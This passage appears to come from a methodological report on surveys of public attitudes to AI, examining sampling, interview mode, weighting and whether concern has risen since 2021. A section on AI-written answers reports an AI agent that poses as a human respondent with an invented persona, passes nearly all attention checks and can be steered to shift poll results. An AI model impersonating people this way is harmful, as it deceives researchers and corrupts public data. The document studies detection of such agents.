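In rich countries the problem is much smaller. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a British government tracker, added telephone interviews with 209 people who rarely use digital services. In 2023, 38% of the telephone respondents who had heard of AI expected it to have a negative impact on society, compared with 25% in the main online sample. Even if such people were a tenth of all adults, including them would raise the national figure by only 1.3 points.

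### How accurate are opt-in panels?

The best way to test a sample is to ask its members about things for which the right answer is known. Pew Research Center (2023) gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 American adults in the summer of 2021, through three opt-in providers and three randomly recruited panels. It asked about facts such as voting, health and living arrangements, and compared the results with government data on 28 variables, divided into 77 categories. For each variable, it averaged the size of the differences between the survey and official figures, regardless of direction. The average error was twice as large in the opt-in samples as in the randomly recruited ones.

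No government counts how many people are worried about AI, so nobody can measure the error for that question directly. The error could be smaller than for voting or health if the people who join panels feel much the same about AI as everyone else. The study also covered only the United States, and an opt-in panel in Nigeria may be much less representative than one in Ohio.

Some of the error comes from false answers, which weighting can't correct. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) cites work by Kennedy and colleagues, who found significant error of this kind in commercial opt-in surveys. Some respondents lie about who they are. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Leib Litman found online groups where people trade advice on getting into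 paid surveys and buy and sell worker accounts. Many apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English.

In international comparisons, this kind of fraud may cause some answers to be counted in the wrong country, which makes countries look more alike than they are. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another are nervous about AI. If a tenth of the first country's sample actually lives in the second, the first country's result falls to 58%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 18.

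Random recruitment doesn't solve non-response. Verasight, a company that sells survey samples, cites an analysis of 355 polls of likely voters before the 2020 US election. The polls with probability samples had an average error of 6%, higher than that of the other polls, and all 81 of them overestimated Joe Biden's share of the vote. Verasight has a commercial interest in this argument, but 81 errors in the same direction can't be chance. Polls on AI would have a similar problem only if people who avoid pollsters feel differently about AI.

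### Answers written by AI

AI models can now take surveys in people's place. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) describes an AI agent he built to pose as a person. The agent has an invented age, income and education, and it remembers its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. Westwood also showed that anyone running such agents could instruct them to shift a poll's result.

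How often this happens is much less clear. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood conflates separate problems: a person asking a chatbot for help with one question, an agent completing a whole survey when someone gives it the link, and an agent joining a panel and staying there undetected, which is harder still.

Later studies measured different parts of the problem. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their Prolific records. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried out tests for AI on people in person, then used the best five on seven platforms. Andrew Gordon, who works for Prolific, led a study of 13 sample providers, which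 Retraction Watch reported on in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a small pilot study on Prolific.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution* | People who copied or pasted text on a page with an open question | 45% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | People who had ever used ChatGPT on a study | 68% |
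| Sehgal and colleagues | Completed studies in which ChatGPT helped | 1.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who failed at least one of five AI tests | 6% (Prolific) to 41% (MTurk), 2.4% in person |
| Gordon, in Retraction Watch | Responses flagged as probably not human | Under 1% at 12 providers, about 16% at MTurk |

The figures of 68% and 1% describe the same 408 people. On average, each had completed about 1,750 studies and used ChatGPT on 17 of them, and 21 people accounted for nearly two thirds of the assisted studies. The true rate may be higher, because Sehgal and colleagues couldn't see the use of other AI services, which most of these people also used. MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, did worst in both studies that tested it. Gordon thinks older, simpler bots wrote most of the answers flagged in his study, because those answers were less consistent than people's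 or chatbots'. Prolific funded that study and has not released its detection tool, which Westwood gives as a reason for doubt.

AI-written answers are unlikely to have created a noticeable false trend so far on a platform like Prolific. They can't change a percentage by more than their share of the answers. If they rise from nothing to 1% of a sample, they can move the result by at most 1 percentage point, even if every one of them is the opposite of what a person would have said. Sehgal and colleagues also found no detectable increase in AI-written answers between December 2022 and February 2026.

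AI-written answers could distort the results from other panels more. If they rose from 0% to 20% of a sample, and 30% of them said "nervous" compared with 50% of people's own answers, the published figure would fall from 50% to 46%. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 20% of respondents from the Qualtrics panel failed, as did 12% from a panel run by Cint, the company that supplied the British government tracker's online sample in 2023. The Cint figure represents only nine people, and some respondents who failed may have been humans pasting text. Nobody seems to have published such a test for the panels that Ipsos uses around the world.

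This might make people look more relaxed about AI. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Respondents who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, while those who passed gave 1.04. Removing those who failed lowered the MTurk average from 2.33 to 1.22, close to the 0.86 average among people surveyed in person. But this is a single question, and people who use AI to cheat on surveys have an obvious reason to call it ethical.

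Cost still limits cheating by the most capable AI agents. One agent, whose designer knew all the detection tests, was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. This limit will weaken as AI gets cheaper. To guard against a false trend, researchers who track opinion over time could run detection tests in every wave and publish results with and without the respondents who fail.

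### Screen, telephone and doorstep

The way a survey is conducted can change answers even when the sample is perfect. On the phone, people have to remember the options and may choose the last one they heard, while on a screen they can reread them. An interviewer may also make people reluctant to seem ignorant or rude, or may accept "I don't know" from someone who would have picked an answer online.

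In Pew's 25-country survey, the share of people who gave no usable answer about their concern and excitement about AI varied with how they were surveyed. These shares are calculated from the published percentages.

| Mode | Countries | No usable answer | Median "more concerned" | Median among those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 10 | 5% to 26% | 30.5% | 33.5% |
| Telephone | 13 | 1% to 6% | 35% | 35.4% |
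| Mainly online | 2 | 0% to 2% | 49.5% | 50% |

Leaving out people without an answer reduces the gap between the face-to-face and telephone countries from 4.5 points to about 2. But the interview method may not have caused the gap, since Pew mostly used face-to-face interviews in poorer countries, where fewer people have heard of AI. Israel is an exception. Pew interviewed Israelis face to face, but about the same share of them had heard a lot about AI as in Hungary and Poland, where Pew interviewed by telephone. In Israel, 16% gave no usable answer, compared with 2% in Hungary and 6% in Poland. That suggests the interview method matters, although one country isn't enough to prove it.

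The United States and Australia, the two countries surveyed mainly online, rank first and third for concern. People may admit worry more readily online, or Americans and Australians may really be more worried. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people in one country to a web or telephone interview. No such experiment on worry about AI seems to have been published, so researchers can't say how much to adjust the figures for the survey method.

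Using the same survey mode each time doesn't guarantee a reliable trend either. Among the British tracker's telephone respondents, the share expecting a negative impact from AI rose from 3% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, while the online figure rose from 20% to 25%. Even with about 200 telephone interviews per wave, sampling error can't explain a 35-point jump. Opinion is also unlikely to have changed so much more in this group, so something about the telephone sample or the interviews probably changed. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation advises caution in comparing the telephone and online results.

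### People without an opinion

About 30% of people in the 2021 World Risk Poll gave no opinion on AI. Excluding them changes the ranking of regions, because their share varies so much between regions. The last two columns of the table below include only people who chose "mostly help" or "mostly harm", and the ranks are out of 15 regions.

| Region | Help | Harm | Rank for harm | Harm, among those who chose | New rank |
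|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Europe | 44% | 35% | 5th | 44% | 11th |
| Northern Africa | 23% | 33% | 8th | 59% | 3rd |
| Northern/Western Europe | 48% | 27% | Joint 11th | 36% | 14th |
| Southeastern Asia | 33% | 27% | Joint 11th | 45% | 10th |

Southern Europeans look slightly more pessimistic than North Africans in the first ranking and much less pessimistic in the second. The difference between women and men also grows: worldwide, 29% of women and 27% of men expected AI to mostly harm people, but among those who chose a side, the figures were 45% and 39%.

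People without an opinion might not split like everyone else if they had to choose. If all the North Africans without an opinion chose "harm", the region's figure would be 77%, and if none did, it would stay at 33%. The range for Southern Europe is 35% to 56%. The two ranges overlap, so the answers alone can't show which public would be more pessimistic if everyone had a view.

Pollsters should include all respondents, even those who have not taken a side, when they estimate how many people in a country expect harm. They can reasonably leave those people out when they report which side has more support, provided they say how many there are.

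### Country averages and population weights

The choice of weights matters just as much for worldwide figures. In the population-weighted World Risk Poll, 39% of people expected AI to mostly help and 28% expected it to mostly harm, an 11-point gap. Counting each of the 15 regions equally would narrow the gap to 3 points, with 35% expecting mostly help and 32% mostly harm.

Most of that difference comes from China, where 56% expected help and 13% expected harm. Pollsters could not ask about discrimination in China, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, so the Lloyd's Register Foundation analysis of discrimination leaves them out. In the remaining countries, the global lead for optimism almost disappears. People who had experienced discrimination split 35% to 35% between expecting help and expecting harm, and those who had not split 33% to 32%.

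Ipsos' country average has the opposite weakness because it gives every country equal weight. India and China together have more than half the population of the 32 countries but count for only a sixteenth of the average. Ipsos' averages therefore describe a typical country in the survey rather than a typical person, although Stanford HAI uses the word "globally" for them.

Weighting Ipsos' results by population would not give a reliable figure for the typical person either, because it would magnify the coverage problem. If the Indian sample, which Ipsos calls urban and better off, overstated nervousness by 10 points, the error would add 0.3 points to the country average. It would add more than 2.5 points to a population-weighted average, because India would count for more than a quarter of the total.

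## Has public concern about AI risen since 2021?

Yes, but nearly all of the rise came between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023. Since then, concern has changed little in the largest tracking surveys, except in a few countries. Headlines often compare the latest figure with one from 2021, which makes a single jump look like a steady rise.

### How large a change has to be

Two polls of the same public will give slightly different results even if nobody has changed their mind. If both are random samples of n people and the share is p, the 95% margin on the difference is

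1.96 × square root of [2 × p × (1 − p) / n]

When the share is near 50%, the margin of error for a change between two polls is 4.4 points if each sampled 1,000 people and 6.2 points if each sampled 500. That is about 1.4 times the margin for a single poll, so a reader who applies a poll's stated "plus or minus 3" to a change will mistake some sampling error for real change. Rounding adds more uncertainty, because a reported rise from 50% to 52% could be anything from just over 1 point to almost 3.

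For opt-in panels, these margins of error are a minimum, because the formula assumes random selection and ignores the uncertainty added by weighting. Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous* (2023) gives its online polls an interval of plus or minus 3.5 points for 1,000 people and 5 points for 500. A change between two polls would therefore have to exceed about 5 points with samples of 1,000, or 7 points with samples of 500, to be distinguishable from sampling error.

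A survey of many countries will also show some large changes by chance. At the 95% level, about one country in 20 will show a "significant" change even when opinion there hasn't changed. A 30-country survey will produce one or two such changes on average, and the probability of at least one is 79%. The simplest correction divides the 5% risk by the number of countries, which for 30 countries raises the multiplier in the formula from 1.96 to 3.14.

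Between 2025 and 2026, changes in Ipsos' figures for excitement about AI products ranged from a 7-point rise in South Africa to an 8-point fall in Britain and Germany.

| Country | Change in "excited" | Sample | Usual margin | Margin when testing 30 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | +7 | 500 | 6.2 | 9.9 |
| Britain, Germany | −8 | 1,000 | 4.4 | 7.0 |

South Africa's rise may well be chance, since it passes the usual test but fails the stricter one. The British and German falls pass both, but only narrowly with Ipsos' wider intervals, which raise the stricter margin to 7.9. The next survey wave will be better evidence than either test of whether these changes are real.

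Averages over many countries are much more precise than national results, because the errors in the national results partly cancel out. If 10 countries have samples of 1,000 and 14 have samples of 500, the margin of error on a change in their average is about 1.1 percentage points. But the effect of anything that changes in all the national surveys at once, such as the order of questions, doesn't cancel out.

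### Practised respondents and a changing word

Panel conditioning is the effect that answering earlier surveys has on people's later answers. Someone who has answered questions about AI may start noticing news about it, or may learn that certain answers lead to more questions. This effect matters for Pew's American trend because Pew draws every sample from a standing panel, even though each wave may include different members.

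A constant effect leaves the trend alone. Suppose that having answered questions about AI before makes people 5 points more likely to say they are concerned. If the share of such people in the sample grows from 20% to 60%, the published figure rises by 0.4 × 5 = 2 points. Pollsters can check for this by comparing new and long-standing members in the same wave. Conditioning builds up gradually, so it is a poor explanation for a sudden jump. (AI-written answers are another possible source of false trends, but on the better platforms they are too rare to matter much.)

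A harder problem is that people now think of different things when they hear "AI". In 2021 many people probably thought of voice assistants or film recommendations, and by mid-2023 they had heard of programs that write essays and pass exams. Suppose that 30% of people are nervous about the first kind of technology and 60% about the second, and that these shares never change. If 70% of the public has the first kind in mind and 30% the second, then 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 60 = 39% will say they are nervous about "AI". If the proportions reverse, 51% will, a rise of 12 points even though nobody feels differently about either technology.

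Keeping the questionnaire the same doesn't stop the meaning of "AI" from changing for respondents. Pew Research Center (2025) still used its old description of AI, but respondents probably had chatbots in mind when they answered. Asking people in every wave what they think of when they hear "AI" would show how much of a trend comes from this change in meaning.

A government that wants to know how people feel about the AI around them can treat such a rise as real. But the rise is weak evidence that people have become more fearful by temperament or more hostile to technologies they already knew.

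### The jump between Ipsos' first two waves

The table below shows the share of people in each wave of the Ipsos Monitor who said AI products make them nervous. Its last column covers the same 24 countries in every wave.

| Interviews | Countries published | Published average | Same 24 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2021 | 28 | 39% | 39.0% |
| May–June 2023 | 31 | 52% | 50.7% |
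| April–May 2024 | 32 | 50% | 49.5% |
| March–April 2025 | 30 | 53% | 51.5% |
| March–April 2026 | 32 | 50% | 49.6% |

The published averages rose by 13 points between the first two waves. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* repeated that figure and described it as a change over the last year, though the interviews were 18 months apart. Ipsos's 2023 report gives the rise as 13 points in its summary and 12 in its charts. The 12-point figure is better because it compares the same countries in both waves.

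The average for the 25 countries in both reports rose 11.4 points, from 39.6% to 51.0%. The change in countries surveyed added about 1.2 points to the apparent rise, because the three that left (China, Russia and Saudi Arabia) had averaged 36% in 2021 and the six that joined averaged 55% or 56% in 2023. Ipsos counts only 24 shared countries, presumably because it left out India, where it had switched to mostly face-to-face interviews. Without India, the rise is 11.6 points, which rounds to the 12 points Ipsos reports.

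Nervousness rose in all 25 countries, by between 1 point in South Africa and 24 points in Italy. If opinion had not changed and each country's figure had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all 25 rising would be about one in 33 million. Excluding India, the rise exceeds the usual margin of error in 19 of 24 countries, assuming the 2021 samples were as large as those in 2023.

Sampling error therefore can't explain the jump, but changes to the questionnaire might. In 2021, Ipsos put a definition of AI before eight statements. The 2023 charts show no definition, and the list had gained statements about excitement, discrimination and the protection of personal data. People who have just thought about discrimination and data protection may well feel more nervous.

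The other repeated statements allow a partial check. Ipsos reports changes for six of them, in the countries surveyed both times.

| Statement | Change, 2021 to 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI products make me nervous | +12 |
| They will profoundly change my life in the next 3–5 years | +7 |
| They have more benefits than drawbacks | +3 |
| I have a good understanding of what AI is | +3 |
| I trust companies that use AI as much as others | +3 |
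| I know which products use AI | +1 |
| They have profoundly changed my life in the past 3–5 years | +1 |

Probably no more than about a quarter of the jump came from the new questionnaire making people readier to agree in general. That would have raised agreement with all seven statements by similar amounts, and the other six rose by 3 points on average. The table also fits a change in the meaning of "AI". People expected much more from AI than before, but were hardly more likely to say they knew which products used it.

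This check would not detect a questionnaire effect limited to nervousness. Such an effect is unlikely to explain everything, though, because other surveys found a jump at the same time using their own questions. YouGov's figure for Britons who see AI as a cause of extinction rose between early 2022 and mid-2023, and Pew's figure for concern among Americans also rose.

The jump probably came late in the 18 months. Ipsos also asks people for predictions about the coming year, and World Economic Forum (2023) reports the results for 2023 from 24,471 adults in 34 countries. On average, 27% thought a rogue AI program was likely to cause problems around the world that year, almost the same as the year before. The question measures expectations of a rather dramatic event, but the result gives no sign that alarm was already growing before ChatGPT became famous.

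The evidence supports the first part of the claim. People in most of these countries became more nervous about what they call AI, by an average of about 10 points after some adjustment for the questionnaire.

### What has happened since

Average nervousness across the 24 countries then levelled off. It was 50.7% in 2023 and 49.6% in 2026. Ipsos also concludes from its data that attitudes have not shifted much since ChatGPT arrived.

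Published figures for 2025 differ slightly. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) gives 53% nervous and 52% excited across 30 countries. Stanford HAI gives 52% nervous and 53% excited, apparently because it added results for China that Ipsos had supplied separately. People in China are less nervous and more excited than most, so including them is enough to change the rounded figures and put excitement ahead of nervousness. This is probably also why Stanford HAI's chapter gives the rise in nervousness since 2024 as 2 points in one place and 3 in another.

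The 24 countries in the table averaged 51.5% in 2025, below the published 53%, because people in the six countries left out were more nervous than those in the rest. India, one of the six, was at about 65%.

For 30 countries with results in both years, the nervousness figures in Ipsos' 2026 report average about 50.4% for 2025 and 50.7% for 2026. That 2025 average is well below the 53% that Ipsos published at the time, and a different list of countries can hardly explain the gap. Swapping two countries out of 30 would lower the average by 2.6 points only if the new ones were 39 points below those they replaced. Some national figures for 2025 may therefore differ between the two reports. Nervousness either fell by about 2 points between 2025 and 2026 or stayed about the same, depending on which 2025 figures are used.

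Results in some countries kept changing even though the average was flat. This table shows results from the first wave, from 2023 and 2024 as reported in Ipsos (2024), and from the latest wave.

| Nervous | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 63% | 64% | 64% |
| Britain | 50% | 65% | 64% | 62% |
| Australia | 51% | 69% | 64% | 67% |
| South Korea | 32% | 44% | 40% | 40% |
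| India | 53% | 58% | 51% | 63% |
| China | 30% | not surveyed | 34% | 40% |
| Japan | 20% | 23% | 25% | 31% |

Japan is the clearest exception, having missed most of the 2023 jump and become more nervous since. The first two increases, of 3 and 2 points, are each within the margin of error for samples of 1,000, but the 8-point rise since 2023 passes even the stricter test for comparing many countries. Japan remains one of the least nervous countries in the survey. There is still some doubt about which Japanese word for "nervous" its respondents saw, but this affects the level more than the trend if the word stayed the same.

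Stanford HAI found that nervousness about AI rose more in India than in any other country between 2024 and 2025, by 14 points. That rise is far too large to be chance, but 2024 was an unusually low year for India. Measured from 2023, the rise to 2025 was about 7 points. The survey method also changed. Ipsos interviewed its whole Indian sample online in 2021, but in 2023 it interviewed about 1,800 of 2,200 respondents face to face. Indians are probably more nervous than in 2021, but the sharp changes in between look more like the result of changes in the survey than changes in opinion.

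### Fifteen points in the United States

In June 2026, 52% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. The trend looks different when the surveys in between are included. The results from those surveys up to 2023 come from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 132* (2023).

| Interviews | More concerned | More excited |
|---|---|---|
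| November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% |

Of the 15-point rise in concern, 14 points came in less than eight months, between the week of 12 December 2022 and the start of August 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about two weeks before the December interviews, so most people had probably not yet tried it by then. Over those months, the share who were equally concerned and excited fell by 10 points, and the share who were more excited fell by 5. Most of the net movement towards concern therefore came from people with mixed feelings.

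Pew changed its question wording after the first wave, but this doesn't undermine the finding that concern rose. Concern rose by only 1 point across that change, and the jump came between two waves with identical wording. It is safer to start the trend in December 2022, which leaves out only that 1 point.

There has been no net change since August 2023. The rise from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026 is too small to show a new increase. With 5,023 respondents in 2025 and 3,488 in 2026, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.2 points, and allowing for weighting would make it larger.

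Ipsos' American series follows the same pattern as Pew's, rising 11 points by mid-2023 and barely changing afterwards. This agreement is strong evidence that the pattern is real, because the two surveys recruit respondents and format questions differently and so share few weaknesses. For example, panel conditioning at Pew is unlikely to explain a matching rise at Ipsos.

American concern about AI has risen since 2021 but is no longer rising on either measure. Neither headline figure, however, measures how strongly people feel, so American fear could have deepened since 2023 without either series showing it. For example, someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and now lies awake over AI would give Pew the same answer both times.

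### Two Australian polls that seem to disagree

In 2026, 64% of Australians said the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, up 12 percentage points from 2024, according to Lyons-Jones, who oversees the annual poll by the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy think tank. But the share of Australians who told Ipsos they were nervous about AI fell from 69% to 67%.

Part of the contradiction comes from the choice of starting year, since Ipsos' 69% is from 2023. Between 2024 and 2026, the years that Lowy compares, nervousness in the Ipsos poll rose from 64% to 67%. Both polls therefore show an increase, but the 3-point rise in Ipsos is within the margin of error for samples of 1,000, while Lowy's 12 points would be well outside it.

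The two changes still differ by 9 points. If each poll had 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on that difference would be about 6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If opinion follows a bell curve and people beyond a fixed cut-off give the worried answer, Lowy's rise from 52% to 64% means opinion moved by about 0.3 standard deviations. The same movement would have raised Ipsos' figure from 64% to about 75%.

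The polls probably measure different attitudes. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* asks people to weigh potential benefits against potential risks "to society". A person can decide that the risks outweigh the benefits because the promised benefits have not appeared, without becoming more nervous about the products she uses.

Ipsos' statement that AI has more benefits than drawbacks is a closer match to Lowy's question. In 2024, 44% of Australians agreed with the statement, 37% disagreed and 19% took no side. In Lowy's poll that year, 45% chose the benefits, 52% chose the risks and 3% chose neither. If the samples are comparable, most people who take no side in the Ipsos poll would choose the risks when pressed. Lowy's result therefore depends partly on people with weak opinions, who may easily change their answer.

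Lyons-Jones reports that the trend is uniform across age, education and income groups. It is therefore unlikely to come from, say, Lowy interviewing more older people in 2026, which would have changed the total without changing the results within each age group. A change in survey procedure could still explain the trend, since it could affect every group.

The rise probably reflects a real change in how Australians weigh AI's risks against its benefits, but it doesn't show that they have become more anxious. Two measurements also can't show whether opinion moved steadily or jumped in the last few months.

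### Less trust in 17 countries

The University of Melbourne and KPMG compared survey results from 17 countries in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, with results from the same countries in the winter of 2024–25, and found that people had become less trusting of AI. Because the countries were the same, a change in the country list can't explain the difference. Each survey had 1,000 people per country, so the margin of error on a change in the 17-country average would be about 1 point, and even a modest fall would exceed it.

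The comparison can't show whether trust is still falling, because one measurement comes from before the 2023 jump and the other from well after it. The result would look the same whether trust fell steadily or collapsed in early 2023 and then stayed level or even recovered a little.

Ipsos' figures fill part of the gap, but the trends are mixed. Between 2021 and 2023, people became slightly more likely to say that they trust companies using AI as much as other companies. But across the 30 countries surveyed in both 2023 and 2024, the share who trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data fell from 49.4% to 47.0%. Among Gen Z, the youngest adults in the survey, it fell from 55% to 49%. The published figure for 2025 is 48%, so the fall didn't continue.

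These results are compatible with the Melbourne study, because someone who doesn't trust any company much can still trust AI companies as much as others. Trust and fear can also fall together. A student who catches a chatbot inventing a quotation has good reason to trust it less, and perhaps to fear it less too. The fall in trust is therefore credible for these 17 countries, but it is only indirect evidence about worry.

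### Was optimism growing until 2025?

Stanford HAI reports that "AI optimism is rising, but so is anxiety." Optimism has risen in Ipsos' surveys, where the share of respondents who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products went from 52% in the first wave to 55% in 2024 and 59% in 2025.

The early part of this rise is real but small. In the 25 countries surveyed in all of the first three waves, the average was 50.1% in 2021, 53.0% in 2023 and 52.8% in 2024. The published average rose from 54% in 2023 to 55% in 2024 because China rejoined the survey, with 83% agreeing. Without China, the 2024 figure would have been 54%.

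The 59% for 2025 is harder to explain. Across 28 countries with figures for all three years, the average was 54.5% in 2024, 56.0% in 2025 and 54.1% in 2026. Stanford HAI included China in its 2025 figure, but even if every Chinese respondent had agreed, adding China to 30 countries with an average of 56% would have raised the average only to 57.4%. The 59% may be a copying error, since the same chart shows 55% of people trusting other people not to discriminate, while Ipsos had published 45%.

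National results can also look more hopeful over a long period than over a short one. Stanford HAI lists Britain among the European countries where optimism grew between the first wave and 2025, with a gain of 5 points. But British agreement had risen from 38% to 46% by 2024, so it must have fallen by about 3 points between 2024 and 2025.

By 2026 the figure had fallen from 56.0% to 54.1%, erasing the previous year's small rise. The fall was larger than the margin of error for an average of 28 countries, but so was the rise, and both may have the same cause. Nervousness also rose and then fell.

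| Average agreement | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More benefits than drawbacks (28 countries) | 54.5% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| AI products make me nervous (24 countries) | 49.5% | 51.5% | 49.6% |
| Difference | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Agreement with both the favourable and the unfavourable statement about AI rose by 1.5 to 2 points in 2025, then fell by about 2 in 2026. People can become more hopeful and more nervous at the same time, as they did between 2021 and 2023, but it would be odd for both feelings to grow slightly in one year and shrink by the same amount in the next. A simpler explanation is that respondents in the 2025 wave were slightly more likely to agree with any statement, perhaps because the mix of panel members had changed. Agreement that AI has already changed people's lives also rose that year, from 50% to 53%. The difference between the two statements, which largely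 removes such an effect, hardly changed in three years. If that explanation is right, neither optimism nor anxiety rose in 2025, and agreement simply returned to its usual level in 2026.

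## Are people in richer countries more worried about AI than people in poorer ones?

A country's wealth is a poor predictor of how worried its people are about AI. People in South Korea and Japan are among the least worried in most surveys, and people in the United States and Australia are among the most worried, though all four countries are rich. Even so, pollsters have reported since 2022 that people in emerging economies welcome AI and people in rich ones fear it, although one very large poll found almost the opposite.

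### The claim and the poll that contradicts it

The World Economic Forum claimed that people in richer countries were more worried about AI when it published the first Ipsos wave in January 2022, under a headline about optimism in emerging economies. Ipsos now makes the comparison by region, reporting that people in Asia and Latin America are more likely to be excited about AI products and to see more benefits than drawbacks in them. The Melbourne–KPMG study reports that people in emerging economies trust and accept AI more than people in advanced ones. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* makes a narrower comparison, between two groups of rich countries.

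Stanford HAI lists Southeast Asian countries among the world's most optimistic about AI. It cites the finding that more than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, but people who are pessimistic about AI could expect that too. Singapore is also one of the richest countries in the world, so its optimism is evidence against the claim that people in richer countries are more worried.

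In the 2021 World Risk Poll, people in poorer countries tended to be more worried about AI than people in richer ones. In Eastern Africa, 51% of people expected AI to mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years, compared with 13% in Eastern Asia. Pessimists also outnumbered optimists in the other three African regions and in Southern Asia. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* also breaks down the results by national income, with 35% expecting mostly harm in low-income countries and 34% in lower-middle-income ones.

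Results differed much less by income than by region. North America was also at 34% and Southern Europe at 35%. The 51% and 13% figures come from the two most extreme of 15 regions, and China dominates one of them. The 2021 poll is good evidence that people in poor countries weren't more relaxed about AI that year than people in rich ones, but it doesn't show that they were generally more afraid of it.

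### Four explanations for the conflict

Sample coverage is the easiest explanation to check, because the World Risk Poll recorded who had internet access. Worldwide, people without it were 6 percentage points more likely to expect harm. About 29% of people in Eastern Africa were online. If the same gap held there, an online survey would have found about 47% expecting harm instead of 51%, still far above Eastern Asia. For East Africans online to match the world average of 28%, the gap would have to be about 32 points. Coverage therefore explains a little of the conflict, unless the gap is much larger in Africa than elsewhere.

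The choice of countries also affects the comparison. The International Monetary Fund counts some rich countries, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, as emerging. But results can differ between surveys even for the same two countries. In the World Risk Poll, 57% of Kenyans and 20% of Germans expected mostly harm, a gap of 37 points. In Pew's 2025 survey, 31% of Kenyans and 29% of Germans were more concerned than excited, a gap of 2 points. Neither survey used an online opt-in panel, so neither the choice of countries nor that kind of panel can explain the much smaller gap in Pew's survey.

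The survey year is another possible explanation, but it can't account for the original conflict, because Ipsos conducted its first wave in late 2021, the same year as the World Risk Poll. It might explain the difference between the World Risk Poll and Pew, and we can check this using the poll's 2019 wave. *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020) analyses the 2019 answers by region. The next table compares those figures with the ones from 2021, when the foundation divided Europe into three regions and Africa into four. The last two columns include only people who chose "mostly help" or "mostly harm".

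| Region | Harm, 2019 | Harm, 2021 | Harm among those who chose, 2019 | Same, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 49% | 34% | 65% | 53% |
| North America | 47% | 34% | 53% | 51% |
| Europe | 43% | 27% to 35% | 53% | 36% to 44% |
| Africa | 31% | 33% to 51% | 43% | 55% to 70% |
| East Asia | 11% | 13% | 16% | 19% |

In 2019, Europeans were more pessimistic about AI than Africans, but by 2021 Africans were more pessimistic. Over the same period, the worldwide share of people expecting harm from AI fell only slightly, from 30% to 28%. In North America, nearly all of the fall in that share came from people who no longer took a side.

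Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in opposite directions on two continents in two years, without any event like the release of ChatGPT. The question changed too, and in 2021 it described machines that decide "on their own", but this could explain the reversal only if the changes made Africans more worried and Europeans less worried. The mix of countries also changed, and Lloyd's Register Foundation says the pandemic disrupted fieldwork in 2021. Whatever the cause, a regional ranking that reverses between two waves of one poll is weak support for any rule about rich and poor countries. East Asia is the exception, with low figures in both waves.

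The remaining explanation is that the surveys ask different questions. A Kenyan may look forward to using an AI product and still believe that thinking machines will harm people in Kenya, where few companies build them and many workers could lose out. Ipsos would count her as an optimist, and the World Risk Poll would count her as a pessimist. Testing this explanation would require new data from a split-ballot experiment in several rich and several poor countries.

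### Rich and middle-income countries in one survey

Pew's survey is the best source for checking whether a country's wealth affects concern, because Pew asked everyone the same question and didn't rely on opt-in panels. The averages below are based on the national results from Poushter and colleagues, grouped by the World Bank's income groups.

| Countries | Number | More concerned than excited | Among those who answered |
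|---|---|---|---|
| High-income, English-speaking | 4 | 45.8% | 46.2% |
| Other high-income | 12 | 33.3% | 34.4% |
| Middle-income | 9 | 31.6% | 35.4% |

(The first group is the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia.)

All 16 rich countries average 36.4%, about 5 points more than the middle-income ones. Leaving out people who gave no answer reduces the gap to 2 points, because they were much more common in countries such as India, Turkey and Nigeria. Without the four English-speaking countries, the middle-income average is 1 point higher than the rich one. The gap in this survey therefore comes from those four countries and from differences in how many people didn't answer.

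Even the 5-point gap could easily be due to chance. Concern ranges from 16% in South Korea to 50% in Italy and the United States among the richer countries, and from 19% in India to 48% in Brazil among the poorer ones. If these countries were random draws from two larger groups, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −3 to 13 points. Pew surveyed no low-income countries, so its results can't be used to check what the World Risk Poll found in the poorest places.

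### Do Pew and Ipsos put countries in the same order?

A rank correlation measures how closely two surveys agree on the order of countries, regardless of the size of the gaps between them. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table shows the calculation for seven countries, using Pew's "more concerned" figures from 2025 and Ipsos' "nervous" figures from 2026.

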